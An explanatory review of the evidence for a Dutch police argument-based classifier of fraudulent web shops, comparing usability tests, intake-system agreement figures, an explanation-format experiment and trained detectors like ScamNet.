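A shop's owner could often help the analyst check the advice. An honest owner can point to the terms page that the software missed, and the analyst can verify this in seconds. A fraudster may lie about where payments go, so the analyst would still have to test such claims. One reason not to send the owner the full explanation is that the list of facts that would change the advice could teach a fraudster what to hide. Another is that the precedent identifies another business by its web address. The police could leave out both and still disclose the factors, which would be enough for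 an owner to object that the supposed trustmark logo is just a picture.

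## What evidence is there that it works?

Odekerken and Bex argue for the web shop classifier mainly by pointing to its design. Their 2020 paper contains no experiment. In her thesis four years later, Odekerken reported that the police had a working system, but did not say how often its advice was right, how often it abstained or how much time it saved.

### What the police built

In 2020 Odekerken and Bex were still implementing the system. The January 2022 catalogue entry for Ekhart's thesis describes WEET as a tool that LMIO uses. *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, later in 2022) describes how the Dutch police used their fast stability algorithm in three case studies. In 2023 Odekerken and colleagues reported that their simplified implementation used more than the four dimensions in their published example.

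The police version was simplified, so it may lack some of the later theory, such as precedents with open values. The thesis, defended in January 2025, confirms that the team implemented the system but gives no information on how many shops analysts have checked with it or whether they still use it. The same chapter gives a usage count for the fraud intake system, however.

Odekerken ends the thesis with a formal argument that argumentation-based systems are useful for decision support in law enforcement. Its three main premises are that these systems meet the requirements for police AI (transparency, caution and the ability to handle missing information), that developers can easily model expert knowledge in them, and that their algorithms are fast enough. The argument does not include a premise that analysts make better decisions with these systems than without them.

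Odekerken also considers three counterarguments: experts may find the rules hard to extend, rule sets may become too large, and the list of relevant checks may become too long. Poor accuracy is not among them, but a high error rate would undermine the conclusion even if all three premises were true, since a transparent and cautious system can still give bad advice.

### Three analysts try the interface

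Ekhart came closer to testing with the intended users. Ekhart built a working demonstration of an interface for WEET, using principles of usability and human decision-making, and the tool's developers tested it in five rounds. Ekhart then conducted a cognitive walkthrough, which follows a task step by step to find where a user might get stuck, and tested the demonstration on real web shops with three LMIO analysts. The catalogue entry lists eye-tracking as a keyword, so Ekhart may also have recorded where people looked on the screen.

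Ekhart concluded that usability guidelines made the system easier to use. Combining rules of thumb with the 80/20 rule (that a few items account for most of the effect) allowed "fast and accurate decisions".

Ekhart's summary of the results gives no times or error rates and mentions no analysts who judged the same shops without the tool, so it doesn't show how much faster or more accurate the analysts became. Ekhart also writes that WEET reduces evaluation time by removing manual searching. This is plausible, but it describes the tool's purpose, not a measured result.

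Three people are enough to find a confusing screen, because a button where all three get stuck probably needs changing. But they are too few to show that analysts in general will do well. Even if only half of all analysts could use the interface properly, there would be a one-in-eight chance that three chosen at random all could. The developers' five rounds add little evidence, because people who built a tool already know how it works.

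### Figures from the fraud intake system

Much more data exists on the fraud intake system, which has run on the police website since September 2019. Citizens have used it more than 300,000 times. It has the same argumentation engine as the web shop classifier, so this is good evidence that the engine can run reliably in a public service, though it doesn't show whether the advice was right. The intake system also applies rules to a citizen's answers without comparing cases with precedents, so its use can't validate the classifier's second stage.

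Analysts' decisions match the system's advice on about 85% of the complaints that citizens submit. This is the closest figure to a measure of accuracy. Analysts typically decide independently of the advice, so their agreement is more informative than it would be for the web shop classifier, where they see the advice first and may simply defer to it.

Some disagreements are not mistakes by the system. Odekerken points out that analysts decide later and may have more information by then, for example because a colleague has since labelled the shop mala fide. For this reason, the 85% figure may understate how good the advice was when the citizen received it.

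In another respect the figure may be too favourable, because it covers only complaints that citizens submitted. If the system wrongly advises a victim not to file a complaint and the victim complies, the case never reaches an analyst and doesn't count as a disagreement. The figure also depends on how often analysts accept complaints. If they accepted 85 of every 100, a program that always advised acceptance would match their decisions as often as the system does. Odekerken doesn't give separate rates for different kinds of advice.

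In the system's first years, the police also polled citizens about their experience immediately after they used it. The average score was 4.3 out of 5, which suggests that people found the system pleasant to use. But they couldn't yet know whether an analyst would agree with its advice, so someone wrongly advised not to file a complaint might still have given it a good score.

Odekerken measured speed in a separate experiment. There are 15 facts the intake system can ask about, and Odekerken sampled 10,000 sets of observations for each size from 0 to 15, or 160,000 in total. The smallest sizes must include many duplicates, but this hardly matters for a speed test. Odekerken ran the stability algorithm ten times on each set, and it took 1.7 milliseconds on average, however many facts were still unknown. With no facts known, a program that checked every possible combination of observations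 would have to check 5,443,200.

This shows that the algorithm can decide almost instantly whether to ask another question, but not that the rules are correct. The web shop classifier has different rules and an additional algorithm that compares precedents. The intake system also uses a fast approximate method to find relevant questions. Odekerken reports that this method works well for the fraud rules, but did not test its accuracy on argumentation systems in general.

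### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

The design relies on an analyst to notice when the classifier's advice is wrong. Odekerken argues for transparency because it increases trust and makes mistakes easier to correct. The thesis cites an experiment by Nieuwenhuizen (2020), which found that giving reasons for the intake system's advice can increase citizens' trust in it. But the two benefits can conflict, because an analyst who trusts the classifier more may be less likely to question it when it is wrong.

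In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the form of an explanation affects people's ability to catch errors. They recruited people in Germany through the online platform Prolific and analysed the results of 450 of them. Each participant looked through a simulated social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. For an illegal post, the participant had to choose which provision of German law it broke.

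One group of 150 worked without AI. A second group saw one suggested provision with a short explanation. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both groups with AI, the assistance was correct for one illegal post and wrong for the other. The researchers planted the same error for both groups, which in the third meant giving the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments than the others.

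The groups with AI chose the correct provision in these proportions of cases:

| Type of assistance | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One explained suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Balanced arguments helped a lot when the AI was wrong, most of all when the wrong provision was close in meaning to the right one, which was also the kind of error that misled people most. They did slightly worse when the AI was correct, but that difference could be due to chance. Decisions also seemed to take longer with balanced arguments, at a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

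In these results, balanced arguments lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 28 points when it was wrong. By a rough calculation, they therefore produce more correct decisions overall if the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. The true threshold could be quite different, partly because people may be less alert when errors are rare. The web shop classifier's error rate is unknown, so this calculation can't show which format LMIO should use. It also treats all errors as equally serious, whereas the police might accept slower work to avoid closing an honest shop.

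The classifier's sample explanation supports only one conclusion, so it resembles the single suggestion more than the balanced arguments. It also names a fact that would change the advice. This might prompt an analyst to look for the error, but Sekwenz and colleagues did not test it, since neither group in their experiment saw such a fact. Ekhart describes WEET as showing analysts both bona fide and mala fide features, so the real interface may be more balanced than the sample.

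Odekerken and Bex could make the explanation more balanced without changing the method. The argumentation engine already constructs counterarguments, and the case base could supply the most similar past case with the opposite label. An analyst would then see, for example, that the company numbers are valid but that a very similar shop turned out to be fraudulent.

In the experiment, participants who saw balanced arguments made better decisions, but their explanations were about as good as everyone else's and their penalties were no milder. When the planted error was an overly broad provision, 91.7% of them chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance. LMIO needs sound reasons for a takedown request as well as a correct label, so it couldn't rely on balanced arguments alone to provide those reasons.

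The participants were also not police analysts. They worked alone on an unfamiliar legal task for a small payment. An LMIO analyst has experience with web shops, can investigate further and has a second reviewer. These advantages should help analysts catch mistakes, but after months of good advice from the tool, an analyst may be less careful than a participant seeing an AI assistant for the first time.

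### How trained detectors compare

Researchers who train fraud detectors usually do report accuracy. A recent example is *ScamNet* (2025), by Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, and trained it further on 18,922 websites collected between 2018 and 2021, then on 200 explanations that GPT-4 drafted and people checked and corrected. The model reads a site's address, text, outgoing links and domain registration data, and returns a label with reasons.

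The team tested ScamNet on 2,263 sites that they had found through shopping-related searches in May and June 2024 and that security experts had labelled. It detected 325 of the 340 fraudulent sites (95.59%) and wrongly flagged 11 of the 1,923 legitimate ones (0.57%), for an overall accuracy of 98.85%.

An older detector called Beyond Phish did much worse on the same sites. It had detected 90.10% of fraudulent shops in a test set from 2018 to 2021, but it found only 22.35% of those from 2024. This fits Odekerken and Bex's warning that trained classifiers become outdated. The two test sets may differ in other ways, so fraudsters' changing tactics may not explain the whole drop.

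However, ScamNet complicates the warning, because it still worked well in 2024 even though its main training data came from the same older collection. A better model can apparently recognise new shops without new examples. But fraudsters had not yet had a reason to adapt to ScamNet, so the test doesn't show how well it would work once they did. Bitaab and colleagues also found that GPT-4 without special training did worse than Beyond Phish on the older data, but today's general-purpose models are far more capable, so that result is weak evidence about them.

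ScamNet's 98.85% can't serve as an estimate for the police tool or as an obvious target for it. ScamNet's honest test sites came from ordinary searches, while LMIO checks shops that somebody has complained about. An honest shop with failed deliveries and angry customers is probably harder to distinguish from a fraud than an honest shop found through a search. The proportion of fraudulent shops, 15% in the ScamNet test, is also likely to be different at LMIO.

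Abstention also makes it harder to compare the police classifier with ScamNet, which labels every site. Suppose the police classifier labelled 60 of 100 shops, got 59 right and left the other 40 undecided. It would be 98% accurate on the shops it labelled, but would have correctly labelled only 59% of all the shops. A fair comparison would have to report both figures. It would also need to use the same shops for both systems, with labels from analysts who had not seen either system's advice.

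A trained detector can also leave room for human checks. netidee's *Ethische Rahmenbedingungen Betrugsdetektion* (2026) says that the risk ratings in the Fake Shop Detector, a consumer tool, distinguish AI assessments from manually verified ones. The tool's makers trained three models on more than 6,000 archived shops. They explain that fraudsters often copy parts of their sites, leaving recurring patterns in the code even when the shops look completely different. These patterns could help expose a fraudster who has copied every visible sign of honesty.

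ScamNet also gives explanations, but it generates them as text, and they may sound convincing even if they aren't what led the model to its label. In the police tool, by contrast, the listed factors and the precedent determine the advice.

Three security experts rated ScamNet's explanations from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that all the reasons fitted the label and the information about the site, and 1 meant that most did. The team reports an average of 1.8, but the published counts for 196 explanations average about 1.55. Only 20 of the 96 explanations for fraudulent sites received the top score, compared with 92 of the 100 for legitimate sites. A police analyst would need good reasons most for the fraudulent sites. The experts rated explanations only for sites that ScamNet had labelled correctly, so the scores don't show whether its reasons for a wrong label would help an analyst notice the mistake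 or make the label more convincing.
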